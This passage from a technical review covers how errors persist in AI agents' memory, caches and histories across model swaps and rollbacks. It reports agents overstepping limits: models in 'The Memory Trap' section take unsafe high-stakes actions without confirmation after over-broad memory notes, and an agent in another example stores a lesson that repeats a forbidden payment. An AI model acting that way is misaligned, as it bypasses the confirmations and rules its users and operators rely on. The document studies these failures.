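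In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured these two routes separately. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns, 24 for each of six kinds of information, including preferences, plans and routines. At turn 3 they replaced the model's response with one of two versions that differed only in one claim, which was true in one version and false in the other. They chose separately which version to give to the program that updates the memory and which to give to a second model that played the user.

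| Conversation | Version given to the memory | Version given to the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | True | True |
| Memory route only | False | True |
| Question route only | True | False |
| Both routes | False | False |

Each of the four conversations then continued by itself for 12 turns. One turn after the error, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the false claim in its ordinary responses 58 percentage points more often with both routes open than in the clean conversation. By the twelfth turn, the difference had fallen to 4 points. For OLMo3-7B, the difference fell from 64 points to 7.

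Some of this decline occurred only because the conversation had moved on to other subjects. The researchers therefore also searched the memory for the claim and asked the model about it directly at every turn. The error lasted longer on both measures. An agent that no longer mentions the false rule about Saturdays may still repeat it when the customer asks.

The memory route had a larger effect than the question route on the memory's contents and the model's answers to direct questions. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the memory route, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the false claim had reached the memory (125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo). For Qwen, wrong preferences lasted longest, mainly through memory, while wrong plans and routines depended more on the user's later questions. For OLMo, wrong plans lasted longest.

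Both models are small, and real customers might challenge a false claim more or less often than the simulated user did. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that played the user also judged the results. A second judge, GLM-5.2, rescored all 35,280 outcomes and agreed with the Qwen model on 91.9% of them. It found fewer errors overall, but every total effect kept the same direction.

### Repairing one route or both

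The interaction between the two routes, calculated the same way as for any pair of edits, was mostly negative or close to zero. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the routes overlap, so once one has produced the error, the other adds little.

When the interaction is negative, repairing only the memory or only the user's questions removes less of the error's effect than that source would cause alone. Suppose that the error raises the rate of wrong answers by 60 points through memory alone, by 30 through the user's questions alone, and by 70 through both, an interaction of −20 points. Repairing only the memory cuts the increase from 70 points to 30, a gain of 40 rather than 60, because the questions still carry the error. Repairing only the questions would cut it by just 10 points.

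The researchers then tried real repairs on Qwen, three turns after the error. They repaired the question route by restoring the dialogue history and the model's previous response, and the memory route by restoring the memory. The middle column shows how much more often the model gave the false answer to direct questions than in the clean conversation, averaged over the turns that followed.

| Repair | Excess rate of false answers | Reduction |
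|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | – |
| Dialogue only | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The two separate reductions add up to 97.7%, almost exactly the reduction from the joint repair. So the routes carried almost entirely separate shares of the error in this test, and the operator would need both repairs.

Yao and colleagues found that deleting a memory record had no effect when the agent still had the information in its context. Repairing the memory may have worked better here because the model relied more on a regularly updated memory and less on the earlier conversation. Both kinds of repair need a clean version to restore. The experiment had one, but an operator would need a copy saved before the error.

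### Errors that fade and errors that stay

How long an error stays in memory depends on how the memory is organised. In the main experiment, the model rewrote a single running memory after every turn, and the error gradually dropped out. When Xiao and colleagues instead stored each exchange as a separate entry, the wrong entry stayed, because that system never rewrote entries.

*RoMeRL* (2026) limits how long an error can be expected to last in a store that replaces its entries. If each update corrects a wrong entry with probability at least $\lambda$, the chance that the error survives $r$ more updates is at most $(1-\lambda)^r$, and it lasts at most $1/\lambda$ updates on average, or five updates when $\lambda = 0.2$. If each update also makes 5% of the correct entries wrong, the share of wrong entries settles at no more than $0.05/(0.05+0.2)$, or 20%. In a store that only appends, $\lambda$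 is zero, so there is no such limit.

Rewriting a memory can introduce errors. *Useful memories become faulty* describes a lesson about heat sources that, over repeated rewrites, lost the conditions under which it applied, until it steered the agent towards heat in tasks where heat was useless or harmful. Over a sequence of 15 simulated science tasks, an agent with a cumulatively rewritten memory scored 203 points lower in total than one with a memory written afresh from the same experience.

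An error can also stay in memory and do little damage. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in a memory of text and images. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted records were still there. They raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or stored images still supported the right answer.

Deleting a wrong record still leaves the agent without the right one. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents that had a correct record, a corrupted one or none, with everything else the same. Removing the corrupted record reduced harm, but performance was still much closer to the level with the corrupted record than to the level with the correct one. So for the customer who moved from Leeds to Lyon, replacing "Leeds" with "Lyon" is better than just deleting it.

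### Conclusions built on a wrong fact

An error's effects can grow if the agent stores conclusions based on that error. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, gave an agent 24 facts about invented entities, six of them wrong. The agent combined these facts to answer yes-or-no questions, saved its answers, and combined those answers to reach further conclusions. Twenty steps after each fact arrived, the researchers checked it and corrected it if it was wrong.

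The researchers then asked 462 questions on which an outdated conclusion could mislead the agent. The agent answered 90.7% correctly when the source had been corrected but the old conclusion was still in memory, and 99.6% once the conclusion was removed. They also varied the delay before each correction from 2 to 20 steps. With longer delays, the agent had built more conclusions on the error, and correcting only the source fell further behind a full repair.

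Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards. Suppose a shop offers free redelivery to anyone who lives in Leeds or has placed more than ten orders. If a customer in Leeds has placed twelve orders, the record "qualifies for free redelivery" is still true after she moves to Lyon.

A system can repair nearly all wrong conclusions without tracking the full provenance graph. Chae and colleagues had a model note only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. With long chains of reasoning, these links reached only half of the dependent conclusions but 95% to 100% of the wrong ones, compared with about two-thirds for a random selection with the same number of links and the same accuracy. The links work because they nearly always include a set of facts sufficient to guarantee the conclusion, so changes to other facts don't matter as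 long as that set holds. In live runs, tracking only these links let the agent rebuild 44% to 57% fewer conclusions with almost no loss of accuracy.

The shortcut saves nothing when a conclusion depends on every fact used to derive it. On chained questions from MemoryAgentBench, nearly every dependent conclusion became wrong when a fact changed. The shortcut is also unsuitable for a customer's deletion request, because a conclusion that remains true can still reveal where the customer used to live.

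### Restoring an agent's self-description

Tallam's agent kept 68% of its shift towards decisiveness after its cautious self-description was restored. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and advised on five business decisions, such as whether to approve an odd payment or install a security patch with incomplete information. GPT-4.1 scored the advice from 1 to 7 on several scales.

The 0.68 comes from the scale for the edited personality as a whole. The same calculation gives 0.65 for readiness to act, and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. With five tasks, a one-point change in the score of one response would move the main ratio by 0.04. The judge also rated how well the advice matched the current self-description, and this rating fell from 7.0 to 3.6 after the reversal. One model gave all of these scores.

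A May 2026 revision of the paper adds a pilot that tests GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, without a judge. The pilot measures how far each response is from the unedited agent's, either in characters changed or in the distance between embeddings, which represent meaning. The ratios range from 0.78 to 0.95, higher than in the first experiment.

The pilot's results are weaker evidence than they appear. The memories were 50 general technical questions and answers Tallam had prepared in advance, so they couldn't carry over anything the agent had learned under the edited description. They were also short, and seem to have shortened the agent's responses. GPT-4o-mini's responses averaged 575 characters after the original description was restored, compared with 1,580 for the unedited agent. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't distinguish lasting influence from the effect of any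 change to the context.

A larger planned study would add two conditions. The first restores the description and clears the memory. This gives the model exactly the same input as the unedited agent, so the result is nearly certain in advance. The second replaces the memories with neutral text of the same length, which would show whether extra text alone changes the responses. Neither condition would separate the edit's influence from the simulated users' influence.

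### When one request becomes a standing rule

Users' requests can change an agent's later behaviour without any edit to its self-description. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave models low-risk coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The model finished the chore and wrote a note to its memory. In a new session, it received that note and a simulated high-stakes task where it should have asked the user or run a check before acting.

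| Model | Unsafe actions without memory | With the transcript of the chore, or the model's note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | Transcript: 10% to 60% across both models; note: 66% to 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | Transcript: as above; note: 35% to 58% |

Notes had a larger effect than transcripts in all eight comparisons, so saving a request as a note usually spread it further than leaving it in the transcript. On a rubric, 93% of 599 notes scored as broader than what the user had said. One note recorded that the user didn't want the agent to ask for confirmation before taking actions, but left out the chore the request was about. The breadth of a note didn't reliably predict unsafe behaviour, though, so an operator can't find the dangerous notes just by reading them.

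In another version, the user only asked the model to prioritise speed. Sonnet's notes from those sessions led to unsafe actions in 51% and 57% of cases on the two sets of tasks that required asking the user. Tallam's simulated users also asked for speed, so their requests alone might have made that agent more decisive.

An agent can also store its own mistake as advice. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls this the self-confirmation trap. In its example, an agent tries to use travel certificates to pay for a booking change, though the rules forbid this. When the payment fails, the agent concludes that its steps were in the wrong order and saves a lesson to reorder them and try again. The lesson still includes the forbidden payment, so the agent may attempt it again on the next booking.

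### A store that fills with false records

An agent that saves its own answers can fill its memory with false ones, even without a bad lesson. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with one question about an invented company. The memory started with ten records, nine of which gave a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the harness drew eight records at random, asked the model for the figure and appended its answer to the memory, so the agent itself wrote every false record after the first nine.

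Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with a mostly false store and 39 with a mostly true one. In the other eight, 31% to 51% of records were false at the end. Two runs with Gemma 3 27B ended very differently even though seven of the first eight records retrieved in each were false. In one, the model still gave the true figure, went on to give it 148 times out of 150, and ended with 6.9% of records false. In the other, it copied the false figure at once and ended with 99.4% false, the highest share possible because the single true record could never leave the store.

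Chen and colleagues describe each model by how often it writes a false answer when a given share of the retrieved records is false. If $\gamma_{\mathrm{eff}}(f)$ is the average of this rate over random draws from a store in which a share $f$ of the $n$ records is false, then each step changes $f$ by about

$$\frac{\gamma_{\mathrm{eff}}(f) - f}{n}$$

The store gets worse on average if the model writes false answers at a higher rate than the share already in the store. For four of the five models, the formula predicted a gradual improvement from the starting point, yet between 68% and 82% of their runs ended with a mostly false store. The average direction doesn't determine the outcome, because a few early answers can change the share of false answers in a small store. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the state after two steps predicted which way the run would end.

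In a related test, one in ten records in the store was false at the start. When the harness retrieved records at random, 53% of runs ended with a mostly false store, compared with 3% when it retrieved them by similarity. But when nine in ten records were false at the start, similarity search raised the share from 93% to 100%. It returned much the same records every time, so the store moved towards whichever answer was in the majority at the start.

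A model's trained knowledge partly protects it from copying false records. When Chen and colleagues tested models on real capital cities and every retrieved record was false, the models copied the false answer 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. With invented facts, using a more capable model didn't solve the problem, as all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended mostly false.

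Early corrections helped more than late ones. Adding one true record multiplies the false share by $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.91 in a store of ten records but 0.994 in a store of 159. The researchers replaced 15 of the 150 answers with true ones, at different times:

| When the true records arrived | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Evenly throughout | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
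| Never | 47% |

These percentages come from only 15 runs each. In a larger sample of 220 runs each, the three schedules ranked in the same order, but the rate without corrections was much higher. A filter that accepted only answers consistent with the existing records backfired because most of those records were false. It kept the false records in place, and every model's store ended up 99.3% false.

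An ordinary agent rarely answers the same question 150 times, so these rates don't predict how often its memory will fail. The arithmetic does apply to a shop's agent that adds entries to its memory but never replaces them. If the agent has saved "Leeds" after each of fifty orders, adding "Lyon" once will barely change what a random draw from those entries returns.

### When a reduced memory budget returns

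Temporarily changing the size of an agent's memory can also have lasting effects. Cloud providers adjust resources as demand and cost change, so an agent might lose most of its storage for a while and then get it back. In *CrystalMem*, Wu and Huang (2026) used steps to cut an agent's memory budget to a quarter of its original size and then restore it, testing Qwen2.5-7B in seven environments.

| Method | What it does when space runs out | Performance at a quarter of the budget, relative to the start | Points still missing after the budget returned |
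|---|---|---|---|
| LRU | Deletes the least recently used entries | 58.5% | 17.5 |
| Mem0 | Summarises entries | 70.3% | 12.4 |
| One-way compression | Shortens entries in stages and never rebuilds them | 75.5% | 10.1 |
| CURATOR | Deletes the entries it rates least valuable | 79.0% | 6.6 |
| CrystalMem | Shortens entries in stages and rebuilds them later | 84.1% | 1.1 |

The space came back but the deleted entries didn't. For methods that either keep an entry whole or delete it, Wu and Huang prove a lower bound on the expected loss compared with an agent whose budget never shrank:

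$$\sum_{e} u_e\,(1 - p_e)$$

The sum covers every entry $e$ deleted during the squeeze. $u_e$ is how much the entry would contribute to the agent's final performance, and $p_e$ is the highest chance that the same information arrives again. A customer's address arrives again with her next order, so deleting it does little harm. If she mentioned only once that the doorbell is broken, the agent probably won't get that information again.

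The bound assumes that the contributions of separate entries can be added together. Wu and Huang estimated it for seven methods of this kind, and the measured loss fell below the estimate in about a third of cases, so the formula is only a rough guide.

CrystalMem avoids the bound by keeping a shortened version of each entry, along with important phrases, names and outcomes. When space frees up, the model writes a fuller version from what remains and from related entries. A check rejects any reconstruction that doesn't match the saved details. It rejected 6.9% of reconstructions from lightly shortened entries and 27.5% of those from the shortest ones. Without the check, average performance fell by 2.8 points because unverified reconstructions entered the memory.

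The rebuilding accounts for most of the recovery. When Wu and Huang allowed no computation for rebuilding, the remaining loss was 6.5 points, about the same as CURATOR's. An operator handling a deletion request also has to find the shortened versions, since the system could use them to rebuild the entry the customer wanted deleted.

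## Changing the model while keeping its memory and context

An agent's memory often outlasts the model that wrote it. The shop might move its delivery agent to a newer model, or to a cheaper one for routine orders, while keeping the records, conversations and bookings. In the update rule, switching models sets the weights $\theta$ and leaves the context, memory and environment as they are. The old weights can still affect what the agent does, because they produced the KV cache, much of the text in the context and many of the notes in memory.

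### New weights in the middle of a response

The fastest replacements happen during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and an optimizer changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Answers vary in length, so a system that waits for the longest one leaves many of its processors idle. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this wait by pausing briefly, loading the new weights and continuing the same half-written answers. It reached the same rewards about twice as fast as a conventional system.

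After each update, the cache for the earlier part of an answer still comes from older weights. Piché and colleagues tested whether this matters with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics problems. They saved the weights after every training step, then generated answers of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next saved version about every 64 tokens. They compared the model's predictions with those of the newest version using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Keeping the old cache gave only a slightly higher divergence than recomputing it at every switch. They keep the old cache because recomputing it would slow generation.

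Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *Arctic-SWE*. They trained coding agents whose sessions can last 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, long enough to span several updates to the model. Some layers of their hybrid model, Qwen3.5-4B, use ordinary attention, while others compress the context so far into a fixed-size state that they update after each token.

Liu and colleagues took sessions from three points in training, cut them to about 32,000 tokens, and built the caches with weights that were ten updates old. An old attention cache alone changed the model's next-token predictions by a divergence of 0.00038, and an old recurrent state alone by 0.00035. Together they gave 0.00072, which is about the sum of the two and 5.7 times what rounding errors produce. They therefore discard every cache after each update and run prefill again.

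It's unclear how much this helps on its own, because the reported gain also reflects better-matched arithmetic and scheduling. Together, these changes raised success on a small set of training tasks from around 80% to more than 93%. The problem may also have been smaller in the main training run than in the test, because the main run dropped any session more than eight updates old.

*KV4-RL* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also rebuilds the cache when an unfinished answer continues after a model update, but it keeps the text already written. The answer can therefore contain passages written by several versions of the model, all processed by the newest.

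### Adapters that change while the agent is running

The same problem arises in deployment if an operator keeps training an adapter while conversations are open. In *CacheReforge*, Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) updated a LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-7B up to 32 times while reusing the cache of a 16,000-token text. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the updates raised the score from 7.1 to 16.4 with a fresh cache. With the old cache, the score was 7.0, so reusing it cancelled the whole gain. After four updates or fewer, the divergence was still below 0.007.

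A text edit makes the cache stale from a certain token onwards, while a weight edit makes it stale for every token from a certain layer upwards. If the weight edit changes the key or value matrix in layer $\ell$, the cache is stale from that layer upwards. If it changes the query matrix or the feed-forward network, the keys and values in layer $\ell$ are still correct, and only those in the layers above are stale.

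Recomputing every affected layer is often unnecessary. In 72 tests on a smaller model, the old cache was good enough in 37, recomputing some of the affected layers was enough in 18, and the other 17 required recomputing all of them. In 50 of the 72 tests, the predictions got worse at some point as more layers were recomputed, perhaps because errors in different layers had been partly cancelling out.

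CacheReforge decides what to recompute by estimating a risk for each layer:

$$q_\ell(t) = s_\ell\,\left\|\theta_t - \theta_\ell^{\text{anchor}}\right\|$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current adapter, $\theta_\ell^{\text{anchor}}$ is the adapter version that produced layer $\ell$'s cache, and $s_\ell$ is the layer's sensitivity, which the researchers measure beforehand. When any layer's risk reaches 1, the system recomputes from the changed layer up to the highest layer whose risk has reached 1. With a sensitivity of 50, two updates of size 0.01 would trigger this recomputation if they were in the same direction, but not if they cancelled out.

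Over 32 updates, this method recomputed an average of 5.4% of the layers and took 93% less time to maintain the cache than full prefill. It reduced the average divergence from 0.44 to 0.03. The model's most likely next token matched the fresh-cache result 94% of the time, compared with 84% with the old cache. All 32 updates changed the value matrix in the middle of the model, and the sensitivities are specific to one model and one type of task.

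| | PipelineRL | Arctic-SWE | CacheReforge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model, during training | The model, during training | An adapter |
| Text in the cache | One answer of up to 2,048 tokens | About 32,000 tokens over many turns | 16,000 tokens of documents |
| Type of layer | Attention | Attention and recurrent | Attention |
| Age of the cache | Up to 32 updates | 10 updates | Up to 32 updates |
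| Effect of keeping it | Slight | Small but measurable | From negligible to the loss of all gains |
| Decision | Keep | Discard | Recompute some layers |

The number of updates doesn't predict the harm. In PipelineRL, only the oldest tokens were 32 updates behind, while in CacheReforge the whole text was. The updates also differed in size. Arctic-SWE's hybrid architecture can't fully explain its result, because the ordinary attention cache caused about half of the divergence.

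The effect of a mismatch also depends on whether the model is being trained or deployed. Piché and colleagues partly correct for mismatches in training by adjusting each token's influence according to how likely the current model would have been to write it. A deployed agent has no such correction when it books a parcel. If the shop switches to an entirely different model, it can't reuse the cache, because the new model computes its keys and values with different matrices.

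### Continuing another model's task

Even with a fresh cache, a new model reads a history that another model wrote. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on three sets of linked tasks. In Web Shopping, the agent buys six compatible products within one budget. In Travel Planning, it adds travellers one at a time to a shared trip. In Web Search, it answers a series of questions that build on one another. The researchers replaced the model after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions, then compared the replacement with the same model working from the start.

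A weaker model generally did better with a stronger model's history, and a stronger model did worse with a weaker one's. In Web Shopping, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gained about 35 percentage points when it took over from the 27-billion-parameter version. The effects were smaller but persisted when the researchers compared only runs whose earlier sessions had all succeeded or failed in the same way, so differences in earlier results don't fully explain the pattern.

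It was also copying habits. Let $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ measure a habit in the old and new models when each works alone, and let $h_{\text{swap}}$ measure it in the new model after it inherits the old one's history. Choi and colleagues express the change as a share of the difference between the two models:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{h_{\text{swap}} - h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}}$$

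A shift of 0 means the new model behaves as it would with its own history, and a shift of 1 means it behaves like its predecessor.

| Habit | 4B alone | 27B alone | Shift in 27B with 4B's history | Shift in 4B with 27B's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per product search (shopping) | 3.8 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Steps that mention checking (shopping) | 25% | 32% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Sessions that end without a purchase (shopping) | 17% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.13 |
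| Mentions of earlier sessions per 1,000 characters of reasoning (travel) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Searches with a quoted phrase (web) | 9% | 47% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Steps that mention searching again (web) | 73% | 84% | 0.17 | 0.34 |

The larger model mostly adopted the smaller one's habit of giving up without buying anything, but the smaller model barely lost that habit when given a better history. Choi and colleagues chose habits that distinguished the two Qwen models, so the table doesn't describe behaviour in general.

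In Web Search, the harness summarised the history once it exceeded 128,000 tokens. After the first summary, most of the measured habits moved back towards what the new model did with its own history. This suggests the habits came mainly from the wording of the old text. The researchers then tried editing the history when they switched models. The table shows the average percentage of later tasks completed.

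| Switch | Full history | Reasoning removed | Each session summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B to Qwen 27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 27B to Qwen 4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen 4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Summaries helped when a stronger model took over, though that model still did worse than if it had worked alone from the start. When a weaker model took over, any editing roughly halved its score. The experiment doesn't show how much of that loss came from missing information and how much from missing examples of good work. For agents that switch back and forth, Choi and colleagues summarise only the weaker model's sessions, and only when the stronger model takes over. This beat passing on the full history in all 16 comparisons.

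In their results on physics problems, the small model scored 25.6% with its own history and 39.3% with the large model's. The large model scored 47.6% with the small model's history and 55.4% with its own. The interaction between weights and history is $55.4 - 47.6 - 39.3 + 25.6 = -5.9$ points, so better weights and a better history partly substitute for each other. Replacing only the weights gained 22 of the 30 points between the two models. These figures are rough because there were only 20 physics tasks.

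Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a stronger model that took over with a weaker model's full history closed only 47% of the quality gap between two Claude models, and 36% between two GPT models. Dropping the weaker model's history improved the results, but when a weaker model took over from a stronger one, keeping the history helped.

Changing the model for a single turn can affect the result. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write a conversation and another write the last response. They tried every pairing of nine models. On a test in which instructions accumulate, GPT-5-nano scored 13 points higher after Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after itself, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored nearly 8 points lower after GPT-5-nano than after itself.

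Scores on questions about a passage shifted by up to about 4 points, even though the passage was still in the conversation. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the new model sometimes treats earlier answers as settled instead of checking the passage again. They recommend replaying old conversations through the new model before an upgrade. For the delivery agent, these should include conversations in which the old model got an address wrong.

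### Notes and indexes from an earlier release

A new model could misread its predecessor's notes. Suppose the old model wrote "usual place, mornings", meaning the address in the customer's record. The new model might take "usual place" to mean the address on the customer's last order.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well an agent's memory works after its model is replaced. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and used random codes as answers, so no model could know them from training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each turned the histories into free-form notes and into records with fixed fields, such as "project A – deadline – Friday". Each model then answered questions from its own memory and from the other's.

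| Format | Model answering | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed fields | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed fields | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

A shop moving from Llama to Qwen would lose 13 points by keeping Llama's notes instead of using notes Qwen had written itself, although changing the author of the notes seems to do no harm when the results are averaged over both directions. The records with fixed fields transferred almost perfectly, but Goyal and Ray had designed the fields around the events in these histories, so a real customer's remark about a broken doorbell might not fit any of them.

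Most of the loss came from what the notes left out. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up more space. Having the new model rewrite the old notes in its own style didn't help. But random codes leave little room for interpretation, so misreading could matter more with ordinary notes.

The search index depends on the embedding model, so changing only the model that writes the answers leaves the index valid. If the shop changes the embedding model, the old and new vectors can't be meaningfully compared, because each model places the same text at a different point. When both models produce vectors of the same length, the database doesn't report an error, but the search gets worse.

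Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model whose old and new versions both produce 1,024 numbers per text. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old index and 54.5% after they recomputed every vector. With only half the vectors recomputed, it was 47.5%, so the partial upgrade gave less than half of the improvement. The safe method is to build a complete new index beside the old one and then switch.

### Finding and repairing the fault

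When an upgraded agent gives a wrong answer, the shop can locate the fault much as it would for a failed address update, by replacing one step at a time. Goyal and Ray measured accuracy in normal use ($a_{\text{normal}}$), with the correct stored items supplied ($a_{\text{stored}}$) and with the original event supplied ($a_{\text{raw}}$). The losses are then

$$L_{\text{retrieval}} = a_{\text{stored}} - a_{\text{normal}}, \quad L_{\text{writing}} = a_{\text{raw}} - a_{\text{stored}}, \quad L_{\text{reading}} = 1 - a_{\text{raw}}$$

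When the memory stored notes, writing accounted for 46.7 of the 58.4 points lost, reading for 8.1 and retrieval for 3.6. When it stored pieces of the original text instead, retrieval accounted for 36.4 of the 45.0 points lost and writing for 0.5. These figures include errors the agent would have made without an upgrade, so the shop would have to take the same measurements with the old model to find out what the upgrade changed.

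The right repair depends on where the fault is. Recomputing the index restored at least 90% of the target accuracy in all 96 cases, for about a cent each. Rewriting the notes using only the existing notes never reached that level, because they no longer contained the necessary facts. With the original history, Qwen rebuilt good enough notes in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of 76 cents, but Llama failed in all 48 because it ran out of output space. Keeping the original history is therefore useful only if the new model can process it, and any customer's deletion request must also cover that copy.

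### What to carry over, recompute and test

| Store | When the model changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages, records with fixed fields, and the environment | Carry over | Their content doesn't depend on the new weights |
| KV cache | Recompute; keep parts only after testing with updates of the same size and kind | The old weights produced it |
| Vector index | Carry over if the embedding model is the same; otherwise recompute all of it | Old and new vectors aren't comparable |
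| Adapters and steering vectors | Make new ones for a different model | They were fitted to the old model's internal vectors |
| Conversation history | Test; consider a summary if the new model is stronger | It passes on habits as well as facts |
| Notes and summaries written by the old model | Test in the direction of the change; rebuild from the originals if facts are missing | They contain only what the old model chose to keep |

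A short test isn't enough to approve an upgrade. Goyal and Ray tried to predict a model's accuracy on 140 questions from its accuracy on 20 others, and were wrong by about 10 points on average. A test that short would reveal a failed migration but could easily miss a five-point loss, so the shop should keep the old model and the old index available until it has run the full test.

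## Snapshot and rollback across weights, memory and environment

An operator can try to return the whole agent to an earlier state instead of tracing an error through every store. The usual tool is a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's state. But a checkpoint covers only the stores that someone chose to save, and restoring it doesn't undo actions outside the agent, such as handing a parcel to a courier.

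### What makes a snapshot consistent

Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents, in systems of several computers that exchange messages. Nobody can copy all the computers at the same instant. If an operator copies the sender before it sends a message and the receiver after the message arrives, the snapshot may show a message that was received but never sent. In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport showed how to avoid this error while the system keeps running.

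A snapshot is consistent if it includes the causes of everything it includes. Let $C$ be the set of events that the saved state reflects, and let $e' \prec e$ mean that $e'$ is one of the causes of $e$. Then

$$e \in C \ \text{ and } \ e' \prec e \quad\Rightarrow\quad e' \in C$$

A snapshot may record a message as sent but not yet received, as long as it also saves the message as in transit.

In Chandy and Lamport's method, each computer saves its state and then sends a marker down every connection before sending any other message. A computer that receives its first marker saves its state before it reads anything further on that connection. This works only if every computer takes part, and a courier's system, for example, won't exchange markers with a shop's agent.

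Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, adapt this picture to agents. They treat the context, the memory, the files and so on as separate parts. The recovery boundary $K$ is the set of parts that a checkpoint covers. After a rollback, the state of part $i$ is

$$\hat{x}_i = \begin{cases} x_i^{\text{saved}} & \text{if } i \in K \\ x_i^{\text{other}} & \text{if } i \notin K \end{cases}$$

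A rollback returns the parts inside the snapshot boundary to their saved states. Parts outside the boundary have some other state, often the current one, and the outside world stays as it is. The result can combine states that never existed together.

Suppose that the delivery agent has to send a customer a spare lid. The operator saves a checkpoint, and then the agent does four things:

1. It writes a plan to memory: "send the lid by the morning van".
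2. It books the parcel, and the courier's system returns a tracking number.
3. It saves a shipping label with that number as a file.
4. It adds a note to memory: "lid booked, label saved".

The operator then restores some of the checkpoint and opens a new session with an empty context.

| What the operator restores | What the stores now contain | Event whose cause is missing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
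| Memory alone | A label and a booking, but no plan or note | The booking, without the plan | The agent books a second parcel |
| Files alone | A note about a label that no longer exists, and a booking | The note, without the label | The courier arrives for a parcel with no label |
| Memory and files | No trace of the parcel, except at the courier | The booking, without the plan | The agent books a second parcel |

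The last case, the joint restoration, is the hardest to notice because the memory and the files agree with each other and only the courier's records contradict them. After either partial restoration, comparing the memory with the files would reveal a contradiction.

### What a complete version of an agent would contain

Software teams number each release of a program so that they can return to it. A version number for an agent would have to identify its weights, memory and environment as well as its code.

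| Part | What to record | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapter | The model's exact version and the adapter file | Load them again, or ask the provider for the same version |
| Prompts and tools | The full text of the instructions and the version of each tool | Put the text back; an outside tool may have changed |
| External memory and its index | A copy of both, and the version of the embedding model | Restore both together, or rebuild the index from the records |
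| Context | All messages and tool results | Send the text again and let the server recompute the cache |
| Files and installed software | A snapshot of the file system | Switch back to the snapshot |
| Running processes | Their working memory and open files | Restore them together with the files |
| Outside commitments | Every call to an outside service, with its result | Take a compensating action, if one exists |

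*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) explains why these parts need different treatment. A harness can log and reverse its own task list. It can snapshot an agent's files, but it can't reproduce a lost context by running the agent again, because the model may write something different. Other people can see changes to outside state immediately, and may act on them before the agent tries to undo them.

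Checkpoints usually leave out the weights. In *Reliability-aware AI Agent Execution in Collaborative Edge Computing*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) list what a checkpoint contains: the reasoning context, workflow status, tool results, files and version information. They exclude the weights because every machine in their setting already has the model installed. Leaving them out is reasonable for recovery within a task, when the model doesn't change.

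A rollback over months is less safe. A shop that rents a hosted model has no copy of the weights to save. It can only record the version name and request that version again, which works until the provider retires it. After that, the shop can restore the old memory and prompts but has to run them on a newer model, so the agent may behave differently.

### What current products restore

Wu and colleagues examined twelve systems and described five in detail.

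| System | What it saves | When it saves | What happens on restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps | The agent carries out all later steps again, including tool calls |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | After each task, by default | The agent skips tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete |
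| Hermes | Project files | Before it changes files or runs a command it recognises as destructive | The files return, and the last turn of the conversation disappears |
| Cline | Project files and the matching point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | The user chooses the files, the history or both |
| E2B | The file system and working memory of an isolated machine, including running programs | When the developer asks | A new machine starts from the snapshot |

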